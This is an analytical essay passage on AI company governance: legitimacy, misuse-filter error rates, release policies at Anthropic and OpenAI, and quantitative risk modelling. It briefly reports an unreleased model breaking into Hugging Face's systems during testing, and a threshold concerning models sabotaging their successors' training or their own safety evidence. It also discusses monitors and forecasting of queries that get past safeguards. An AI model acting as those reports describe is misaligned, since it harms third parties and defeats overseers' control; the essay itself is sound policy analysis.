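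Lazar adds a publicity requirement: reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out whether those in power are acting legitimately and with proper authority. He imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 100 litter constables at random, in secret, and keeps no record. A constable who orders a passer-by to pick up litter cannot show that he has any right to do so, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him authority. Some philosophers disagree, and think a government can be legitimate even if ordinary people have no way of knowing that it is. Even so, a company that wants others to accept its decisions would need to show them evidence that it is acting legitimately.

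Lazar wants the explanation to cover which rules the system applied, what data it learned from, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a trivial change in the input would reverse the result, and which people were responsible. The explanation does not have to cover the inner workings of a neural network. An explanation of this kind exposed the unlawful income-averaging rule behind Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme. Lazar thinks the political community is owed such explanations even more than the individual is, because the community's authorisation is at stake.

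Lazar gives two reasons why companies cannot rely only on their users' agreement to the terms of service. First, one person's agreement can affect others who never agreed, for example when shared data support inferences about them. Second, consent carries moral weight only if there is a reasonable alternative to giving it. The second reason has less force for a chatbot with several close competitors than for a benefits agency, which has none.

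A different reply is that people care more about accuracy than explanation. Most patients would choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain better. Lazar accepts this for medicine, where trials can verify results and patients have reason to trust their doctors, who want the same outcome they do. But when a judge detains a defendant because an algorithm predicts a new arrest, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released. Nor can anyone find out what a user would have done if a company hadn't closed her account because she might be planning an attack.

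By this standard, no AI company has full authority to decide for the public what risks to run. Legitimacy comes in degrees, however, and a company has more of it if it works under rules set by a legislature and lets outsiders check that it follows them. Lazar also allows that a good enough end can override the objections to unauthorised power, if no less objectionable means would achieve something comparable. Preventing a catastrophe is the obvious candidate for such an end. Even when the end does override them, he thinks a "moral residue" remains.

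### When a safeguard catches the innocent

Suppose a company releases a powerful model with a misuse filter that checks 10 million accounts. One account in 10,000 is dangerous, which makes 1,000. The filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Both figures sound good, but the share of flagged accounts that are innocent is

(9,999,000 × 0.001) ÷ [(9,999,000 × 0.001) + (1,000 × 0.9)] = 9,999 ÷ 10,899 ≈ 92%

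Innocent users are so numerous that even a tiny error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones. For half the flags to be correct, the filter would have to flag innocent accounts about one-eleventh as often.

If the company suspends every flagged account, it suspends 10,899 people and is wrong about 9,999 of them. Now suppose its staff review each flag, clear 90% of the innocent accounts and mistakenly clear 5% of the dangerous ones.

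| Stage | Dangerous accounts | Innocent accounts | Innocent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the filter | 900 | 9,999 | 92% |
| Still suspended after review | 855 | about 1,000 | 54% |

The review spares about 9,000 innocent users and lets 45 dangerous ones back in. Whether that is worthwhile in terms of expected loss depends almost entirely on the assumed probability and damage of a catastrophe. If each dangerous account has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 billion of damage, readmitting 45 of them adds $450,000 in expected loss. At $20 per flag, the reviews cost another $218,000. The review is then worthwhile if a wrongful suspension costs an innocent user more than about $74. If the chance is one in 10,000 instead, that threshold rises to about $5,000, and the company can justify abandoning review for almost everyone. Nobody can measure that chance well, so a company could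 use a high enough estimate to deny any user the right to be heard.

The Mathews factors do not bind a private company, but they help show what it should do. The private interest varies, since a casual user can switch to another chatbot, while someone who has built a business on the model may lose her income. The risk of error is 92%, and review removes most of it. The cost of review and the public's interest in stopping an attack weigh on the other side, and can justify suspending an account before hearing from its owner, but not refusing to hear from her at all.

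The company can also limit the harm to users who are wrongly flagged. It could block only requests about, say, growing pathogens until someone reviews the case, so that an innocent user keeps her files and can carry on with other work. It could tell her which conversation caused the suspension without revealing the filter's settings. Because explanations could help people game a system, Lazar proposes giving the sensitive details to the public's representatives in a secure setting, much as the CJEU sends trade secrets to a court or authority.

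The large AI companies do offer appeals. In 2025, OpenAI's terms of use let users who believed they had been suspended in error appeal through its support team, and Anthropic had an online appeal form for people whose accounts it had disabled. How much an appeal helps depends on whether the user knows what they are accused of and whether the reviewer looks beyond the original flag.

Appeals are also a poor measure of how often a filter is wrong. Citron saw this problem in the US government's "No Fly" list. Officials will probably study and fix the algorithm if a terrorist gets onto a plane, but probably not if it flags a four-year-old. In the example, suppose the company skips the general review, only 5% of the innocent users appeal, and all of them win. The company would reverse 500 of its 10,899 suspensions, which looks like an error rate under 5%, but 9,499 innocent people would remain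 locked out. To find the true rate, it would have to review a random sample of the suspensions that nobody appealed.

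## Company rules for deciding on release

A company could write a check of that kind into its release policy and refuse to launch a filter that locks out too many innocent users. The largest AI companies publish release policies, but these deal mainly with the catastrophes that such filters are meant to prevent. The companies wrote these policies voluntarily at first and revise them often.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has amended it four times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current in early December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tracks dangerous capabilities and what it must do about them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit legal requirements in California and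 the EU. OpenAI (2026) calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

### Which capabilities trigger the rules

Anthropic's policy has four thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to develop a new weapon, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

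Another threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely through sabotage. In the near term, these are mostly models used inside AI companies, where they could tamper with the training of their successors or with evidence about their own safety.

The threshold for automated research has given Anthropic the most trouble, and the company revised its definition in April and again in July. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The company can also meet it if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the pace means achieving two normal years of progress in one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing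 power and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms, the combined gain is

3 × 3 = 9

and a year at double the pace would bring

9 × 9 = 81

Anthropic compares the actual pace of progress with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help. The second comparison matters when progress would otherwise be slowing down. Suppose the yearly gain would have fallen from 9 to 3, but AI tools bring it back up to 9. Progress is then three times as fast as it would have been without them, but no faster than in the best earlier years, so the threshold is not met. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may continue instead of accelerating. But under this rule, AI could do a large share of the company's research without the threshold being met.

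Even with a carefully worded threshold, the company must judge when it has crossed it. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic reported in a securities filing on November 10, 2026, that it had met the threshold in its policy. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, as the policy allows, rather than on observations of current models. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had already called it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July.

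OpenAI uses two levels of capability, High and Critical, in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical model could open up new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI first rated a model Critical in September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, for its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws.

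OpenAI and Anthropic are more specific about their thresholds than about how sure a company must be that its safeguards work. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the framework for setting no level of assurance, and says this leaves it "not much of a commitment". Anthropic's recommendations call for "a strong argument" that the risk is contained, but the company admits that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment.

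Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta published comparable frameworks in 2025. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version defined "critical capability levels" and, unlike OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, included one for harmful manipulation. Microsoft's framework tracked risks from weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. Meta's framework started from specific disasters, such as the release of a biological weapon, and classified models by how much they would help someone cause one. Meta would not release a model that gave significant help, which it classed as high-risk, until safeguards had lowered the risk. It would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a disaster.

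### Who assesses, advises and decides

When Stelling and colleagues scored company frameworks in 2025, they found it unclear who made the final decision. Anthropic's current policy specifies who makes it. Internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which covers the company's models and their safeguards. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the method, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders to comment too. The report must state the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it.

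The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with development or release, then share their decision, the report and the internal comments with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic (2026), the Trust is an independent body that exists to hold the company to its public mission, and its members own no shares in the company.

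In an ordinary case, the board and the Trust learn about a decision after two executives have made it. They must approve the Risk Report only if marginal risk, measured against other companies' models, plays a major role in the case for going ahead. This puts the strongest check on the argument that a company under commercial pressure would find most tempting. But the policy doesn't specify who decides whether marginal risk plays "a major role", and it makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for judgement calls about interpretation. An executive who wanted to avoid a vote would have a reason to present the case as resting on other grounds.

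Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each model. If it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly, it must publish a separate analysis of that model. The policy assigns approval of relevant release decisions to the Responsible Scaling Officer but does not require the board to vote on each launch.

In April 2026, the Trust gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. It has less power over the policy itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, so the Trust can object to a weaker rule but cannot veto it.

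Employees are another check. They can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. At least 200 employees must also receive the complete Risk Report. Until July, it went to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the information is highly sensitive and the company is growing. Those are fair reasons, but the change also means that fewer people can tell when a published conclusion doesn't match the evidence.

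At OpenAI, staff write one report on what a model can do and another on how well its safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from across the company, reviews both and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. That person can also act without the group, so the group cannot block a launch by withholding its advice. The board's safety committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

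| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Internal experts draft a Risk Report | Staff report on capabilities and safeguards |
| Advice | Colleagues, usually some outsiders | Safety Advisory Group |
| Decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate |
| Board | Learns of the decision; must approve if marginal risk is central | Can review and reverse the decision |
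| Trust | Same role as the board | No equivalent step |

An advisory group depends on the people who prepare its evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Either way, an outsider cannot tell from the framework how many people do this work or how much time they have before a launch.

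The other three frameworks of 2025 also left the decision to people inside the company. Google DeepMind's framework relied on internal councils, Microsoft's on executive officers or their delegates, and Meta's on a leadership team that could approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards.

All these procedures lead up to a decision on release, but a dangerous model can do damage before anyone proposes to release it. OpenAI learned this in 2026, when an unreleased model being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across both training and release. Most of the framework dated from December 2023, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after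 the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its training practices.

One of OpenAI's new rules lets staff pause training or testing without first persuading the chief executive. Automated monitors now watch the company's more capable models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in tests, which adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running those models. When a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A release, by contrast, requires persuading executives who are also responsible for revenue that the risk is low enough.

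### Why Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, paired levels of capability with the safeguards each would require. If the company couldn't put those safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and release, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but version 3.0 removed it. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

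Anthropic's own plan for the new biological weapons threshold differs greatly from what it recommends for developers in general. For models that could replace a leading weapons specialist, it recommends that developers make even well-resourced attackers unlikely to misuse or steal them. This would probably take security at about level 4 on the research organisation RAND's scale, a level meant to withstand most operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of request, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on them. The company expects to meet its own recommendations for the lower weapons threshold but makes no such prediction for this one.

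Anthropic changed the policy because of a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while others continue with weak ones, the least careful companies set the pace of development. The company that paused also can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen when it changed the policy, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

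The old thresholds had also become hard to apply. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective than it would like. The company also came to see fixed lists of controls for future models as too rigid. These are good reasons to replace the lists with arguments about risk, but they don't justify dropping the promise to pause if those arguments fail. The case for that change depends on competition.

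Critics object that Anthropic broke a promise other people had relied on. People deciding whether to work there or defend the company in public could point to its written commitment to pause. According to GovAI, lawmakers also relied on company frameworks as a foundation for AI rules in California, New York and the EU. Competition was also foreseeable in 2023. A commitment to pause is useful mainly when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, so critics can fairly ask what the promise was for if Anthropic would withdraw it once that disadvantage became apparent.

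Anthropic can answer that it always called the policy a living document and published each change. The older promise also had an exception, in a footnote to version 2, that allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. The promise was therefore weaker than many people thought. But an exception for what a rival has actually done is narrower than dropping the general rule because rivals may behave badly in the future.

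The collective-action argument is strongest against a long pause that would let other developers take the lead. It is much weaker as a reason to skip safeguards that take little time or money, and Anthropic doesn't use it that way, since its policy keeps the existing protections against weapons misuse as a minimum. The hard cases are in between, such as a safeguard that would take six months when nobody knows what competitors would do in that time.

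Anthropic can still pause under the policy when nothing requires it to. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30, 2026, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. The pause is evidence against the view that the company dropped its commitment because it would never stop. But the company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses, which the critics wanted the old commitment to prevent. Mowshowitz (2026) allows in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best available alternative and still be "insufficient to meet the moment".

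### Clauses that depend on competitors

Anthropic replaced the general promise with three commitments that depend on what rivals do. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated research threshold:

- If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
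- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The commitments to delay apply when Anthropic is clearly winning the race or when everyone in it is careful. In a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the situation that led the company to change its policy, Anthropic promises only to consider a pause seriously. The required "clear evidence" that no rival will soon catch up is hard to get when companies keep their best models to themselves, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies. The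 November announcement that it had met the research threshold may have brought the first two commitments closer to taking effect, but both still depend on what the company believes about its rivals.

If Anthropic relies on marginal risk, it must use its Risk Report to compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, show how the comparison affected the decision, and give the benefits of going ahead. It must also describe what it did to warn the public and seek regulation. If the absolute risk is significant, Anthropic must acknowledge it, even if its own contribution is small. This rule is better than letting a company report only the difference between itself and the worst developer, because readers can see the total risk the company is asking society to accept.

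By contrast, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts with requirements and lets the company relax them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks in the world have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

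Under these conditions, OpenAI would have to announce that it was weakening its safeguards, but it could still weaken them a lot. Suppose its safeguards stop 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival's stop 80%. If OpenAI relaxed its own to 85%, they would still be more protective than the rival's, but 15 attempts in 100 would succeed instead of one. Whether the change was allowed would then depend on the judgement about overall risk. OpenAI could argue that attackers would use the rival's model anyway, which may be true of some of them. A third company with the same clause could then compare itself with OpenAI and relax its safeguards to 86%. Public announcements would at least let outsiders see companies lowering their safeguards in this way.

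Google DeepMind set a broader condition in its February 2025 framework. It recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Meta instead made the comparison part of its threshold. Under that threshold, a model does not "uniquely" enable a disaster if people could already cause it with other tools, so a competitor's dangerous release could lower the rating of Meta's next model without any change to the policy. Outsiders would find this harder to notice than an adjustment by OpenAI, because Meta would have no exception to announce.

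Microsoft's 2025 framework had the firmest wording of the group. The company promised to pause development and release if it identified a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. Anthropic's history is a reason for caution about such wording, since the company made an equally firm promise and weakened it once it expected that keeping it would become expensive.

### Harms that fall outside the thresholds

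Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risk, by which it means harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. It leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy, which governs what customers may do, and to its research on the effects of AI on society. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Neither definition would cover a chatbot that contributed to a hundred suicides, or a model that gave worse medical advice in one language than in another.

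Besides the size of the harm, OpenAI considers whether it would be immediate or impossible to remedy, which is one of several tests a risk must meet to be tracked under the Preparedness Framework. Dependence on a chatbot usually develops over months, and a company can change the product in the meantime. That is a sensible reason to use a different procedure for dependence, but the procedure protects users only if it can stop a launch, as the framework can.

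OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, saying it did not fit the company's criteria for severe harm. In the first version, the category's Critical level covered content that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their own interests. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society has to provide part of the answer to persuasive AI, but thinks OpenAI is still responsible for its share. OpenAI's later Frontier Governance Framework, written for regulators, has a section on harmful manipulation. The EU Code requires companies that sign it to judge whether such risks are acceptable before they put a model on the market. In principle, manipulation can therefore block a launch at OpenAI under the newer framework, even though the Preparedness Framework has no threshold for it.

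In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. A bad result could lead staff to delay a model, but a test is weaker than a threshold unless the company also commits to a minimum score and names someone who can refuse to release the model.

Microsoft's review of sensitive uses, which is separate from its framework for advanced models, is probably the clearest way for concerns about discrimination and individual rights to affect a release decision. It covers systems that could deny people important services, injure them physically or psychologically, or infringe their human rights. In 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had refused to supply a California police force with facial recognition for its cars and body cameras. The system had been trained mostly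 on pictures of white men, and Smith expected it to lead officers to stop women and members of minorities by mistake more often. Microsoft could predict who would be harmed because the decision concerned one customer and one use. A general model has no fixed set of uses at launch, so a company would have to test it separately for different groups of users and decide in advance how large a gap in results it would accept.

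Safeguards can also do harm that the thresholds don't measure. Anthropic's policy calls for misuse filters that attackers cannot easily get around, with exemptions for vetted users, such as researchers with a legitimate need. It sets no limit on how many legitimate requests the filters may block and gives blocked users no right to an explanation. The company may deal with both elsewhere, but its release policy gives credit for the attacks a stricter filter stops without counting the people it wrongly blocks.

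## Models of catastrophic risk and expert estimates

To credit a filter with the attacks it stops, a company has to estimate how many attacks there would be, how many would succeed and how much damage each would do. A capability test measures none of these. Risk modellers describe one way that harm could come about, split it into steps and put a number on each. For deliberate misuse, the usual formula is the one that Anterola and colleagues used, with the number of attempts split in two:

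yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) fills in this formula for nine kinds of cyberattack. It comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, and follows the general method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*.

### A ransomware attack in numbers

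The most fully documented scenario is a ransomware attack. A group of about ten criminals with about $1 million in resources breaks into a firm with 75 to 250 employees through a known flaw in internet-facing software. The group copies the firm's data, encrypts the originals, and demands money for the key and for keeping the data private. The first version of the model is a baseline that assumes AI gives the criminals no real help.

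Nobody publishes a count of such groups, so Murray and colleagues start with an estimate of about 700 affiliates, which are crews that rent ransomware from bigger gangs. They estimate that about 200 of these are ten-person groups. They assume that 40% of those groups attack firms of this size, that 40% of the groups attacking such firms both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the groups doing both get in through a software flaw. The result is about ten groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

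Their estimates of the number of attempted attacks a year vary with the method. A group's staff time would allow about 150, records of past successes suggest 350, and the income a group needs to keep going suggests 400. They settle on 200, giving most weight to staff time.

They work out the chance of success using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. For each step, they estimate how often a group that had completed the previous step would complete this one.

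| Step | Best estimate | Plausible range | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in through the flaw | 60% | 25–90% | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% | 30% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% | 21% |
| Map the network | 85% | 70–95% | 18% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% | 12% |
| Gather valuable data | 90% | 75–95% | 10% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% | 80–100% | 9% |
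| Copy the data out | 85% | 70–90% | 8% |
| Encrypt the systems | 80% | 60–90% | 6.4% |

About 30% of victims pay, and the average payment is $550,000, which works out at $165,000 per successful attack. Recovery costs another $650,000, so the damage is about $0.8 million:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, a thousand times more. Ransomware is a good demonstration because police and security companies have collected figures on it for years. A model of an engineered pandemic would have the same structure but almost no data to support it.

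Multiplying the best estimates ignores the ranges and usually doesn't give the average result. If the number of groups had a best estimate of 10 and firm limits of 1 and 40, a common formula for expert estimates would put the mean at (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) ÷ 6 = 13.5. The paper therefore uses Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each factor from its range and multiplies the values, and it does this 100,000 times. All the values in a draw come from the same expert, so that a pessimist's estimates stay together.

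For criminals with the best AI of October 2025, the most common simulated result was $103 million a year, but 5% of results were below $9 million and 5% were above $1.7 billion. The similarity to the $102 million baseline doesn't show that AI adds nothing, because the baseline was calculated by simple multiplication, not simulation. For an AI system that could solve every task in the benchmarks used, the most common result was $196 million, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion. Models have improved a great deal since October 2025, so the first set of figures is out of date.

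### From benchmark scores to probabilities

No data connect a benchmark score to a crime rate, so the modellers ask experts to estimate the link. In an earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) looked at a single step, the creation and use of malware. They told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group would manage this step 25% of the time without AI. They then showed the experts five puzzles from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. The fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours, depending on the puzzle. For each puzzle, the experts had to assume that it was the hardest one the group's AI could solve, and estimate the group's chance of success. They then discussed their estimates with others and revised them.

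The experts estimated the chance at 30% to 35% with the models of the time and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Only seven experts finished, and the organisers discarded the answers of two who had misread the question.

Much of the spread came from a disagreement between two discussion groups. For a puzzle that had taken humans about four hours, three experts in one group gave 55% to 60%, while two in the other gave 33%. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so an AI system with that skill would help them a lot. The second thought that the puzzles are neat and isolated, unlike real malware work. A trial in which people attempt something closer to the real task might settle the matter, but harder puzzles would not. Because the formula multiplies its factors, this disagreement alone changes the final loss by a factor of about 1.8.

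For the full ransomware model, Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine took part. The model has ten factors that AI might affect, with five benchmark tasks for each, so every expert had to supply 50 estimates twice. Some experts gave narrow ranges even though their estimates were far from the rest of the group's, which suggests overconfidence, though the group could also be wrong.

Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have taken too long, so the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented security specialists. They compared its answers with the human experts' on the ransomware scenario. Its probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. In some comparisons, the increase in total risk based on the human experts' estimates was more than ten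 times the increase based on the model's. The simulated results above come from the language model, so they may well be too low. In two scenarios, the estimated risk fell when criminals gained AI, partly because the language model gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the highest values. The researchers advise against using the paper's exact figures for decisions yet.

### Fault trees and coarse bands

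Nuclear and aerospace engineers often work backwards from a disaster instead. They draw a fault tree, with the disaster at the top and the failures that could cause it below. If two things must both fail, and they fail independently, the engineers multiply the probabilities. If either failure is enough, they use

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

Suppose a reactor loses cooling if both of its pumps fail or if one pipe bursts. Each pump has a 1 in 100 chance of failing and the pipe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bursting. Both pumps fail together 1 time in 10,000, so the chance of losing cooling is about 1.1 in 1,000. The fault tree also shows that a third pump would hardly help, because most of the risk comes from the pipe.

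Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why this works less well for AI. Engineers know the parts of a power grid, how they connect and how often each one fails, but nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also reach its goal by a route that its designers never put in the tree.

They keep the discipline of the older method but start from the system's features, such as its capabilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use. Assessors go through a list of these features and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They record their evidence and assumptions, and place likelihood and severity in broad bands, typically a factor of ten wide, because they have no data for anything finer.

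Bands reflect uncertainty better than decimals, but they may be too wide to support a decision. If the likelihood is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the harm is between 1,000 and 10,000 deaths, the expected loss ranges from 0.1 to 10 deaths. That is a hundredfold range, and in the earlier example of a company choosing between a full and a restricted release, doubling one probability was enough to eliminate the value of full release. Bands are more useful for finding the few risks that need closer study.

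### What a clean test can rule out

For failures that show up in ordinary conversations, a company can count instead of asking experts. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would give a clean result 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gave the earlier limit of three per million after a million clean tests. After 100,000 clean tests, the limit is 3 in 100,000, or up to 30,000 failures a day at a billion daily conversations. To rule out more than one failure a day, the company would need three billion clean tests.

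Even the limit of 3 in 100,000 holds only if the tests resemble real use and the grader catches every failure. If the grader misses half the failures, the limit doubles to 6 in 100,000. Rewording 100 prompts a thousand times each also gives the company much less information than testing 100,000 separate conversations would.

### Forecasting the worst query

Jones and colleagues get more information from a small test by measuring how likely each query is to produce a failure. A model may, for example, refuse a request 9,999 times and comply once. They estimate this probability by asking the same question repeatedly, or from the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer.

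They then turn to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, such as the highest flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample grow in a regular way as the sample grows. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability for the worst query expected among *n*, the method assumes that

−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

and finds *C* and *k* from the ten most dangerous queries in the test. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 10^6 chance of drawing out a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent has dropped by a third, from 6 to 4. If it drops by another third with each tenfold increase, it will be 2.67 at 10,000 queries and 1.78 at 100,000, which are chances of about 0.2% and 1.7%. A company could have seen no harmful answers in its test and still expect that, among 100,000 queries, one will work about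 once in 60 tries.

To check the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, which is large, but a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. It was too low, the more dangerous kind of error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. In a smaller and more realistic check, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

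None of these checks went beyond a thousandfold increase, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion conversations is a millionfold one. The researchers expect the same pattern to hold at that scale, but a small error in *k* matters more the further they extrapolate. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, whereas real attackers reword a request after each refusal and may find a type of query that the test did not contain.

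A harmful answer is also only one step towards harm. A forecast of this kind could add to the ransomware model the chance that criminals get past an AI model's safeguards. Murray and colleagues assume that they always do.

### When outcomes exist only for approved cases

After release, a company can replace some of its forecasts with records of actual outcomes, but its earlier decisions determine which records exist. A bank, for example, learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and Mansouri (2026) works out in *Hidden Tails* how it affects estimates of the worst losses.

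In one of his examples, a lender knows the outcome for a quarter of its applicants, and half of those defaulted. One tool predicts that nobody will default and another predicts that everyone will, so each is wrong about half of the applicants with known outcomes. If none of the other applicants would have defaulted, the first tool is wrong about 12.5% of all applicants and the second about 87.5%. If all of them would have, the figures are reversed. Either way, the conditional value-at-risk, here the average loss in the worst half of cases, is 0.25 for one tool and 1 for the other, and the lender cannot tell from its records which tool has the lower score.

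More records of approved applicants can't show how often the hidden applicants would have defaulted, so Mansouri has the analyst state how different the two groups could be. A number Γ limits how far the odds of default among hidden applicants can differ from the odds among approved applicants with the same recorded features. If half of the approved applicants defaulted and Γ is 2, between a third and two-thirds of the hidden ones would have. The method then gives the full range of tail losses that fit both the records and that limit. In his simulations, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 cases cut the average width of this range from 0.61 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1, but about 0.09 of the remaining width was ambiguity that no amount of similar data could remove.

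Testing systems only on cases with known outcomes can change which one looks safest. Mansouri compared three models for predicting default, using 390,644 applications made to the lending company LendingClub in 2012. Only 53,367 had led to loans with known outcomes. Judged by the worst 5% of errors, a model that gave extra weight to defaults ranked first on those loans but last when he estimated the errors for all applicants. The other two models kept their order. The estimate for all applicants is shaky because nearly half had credit scores below 660 and no one in that group had received a loan, but the ranking based on approved loans leaves that group out entirely.

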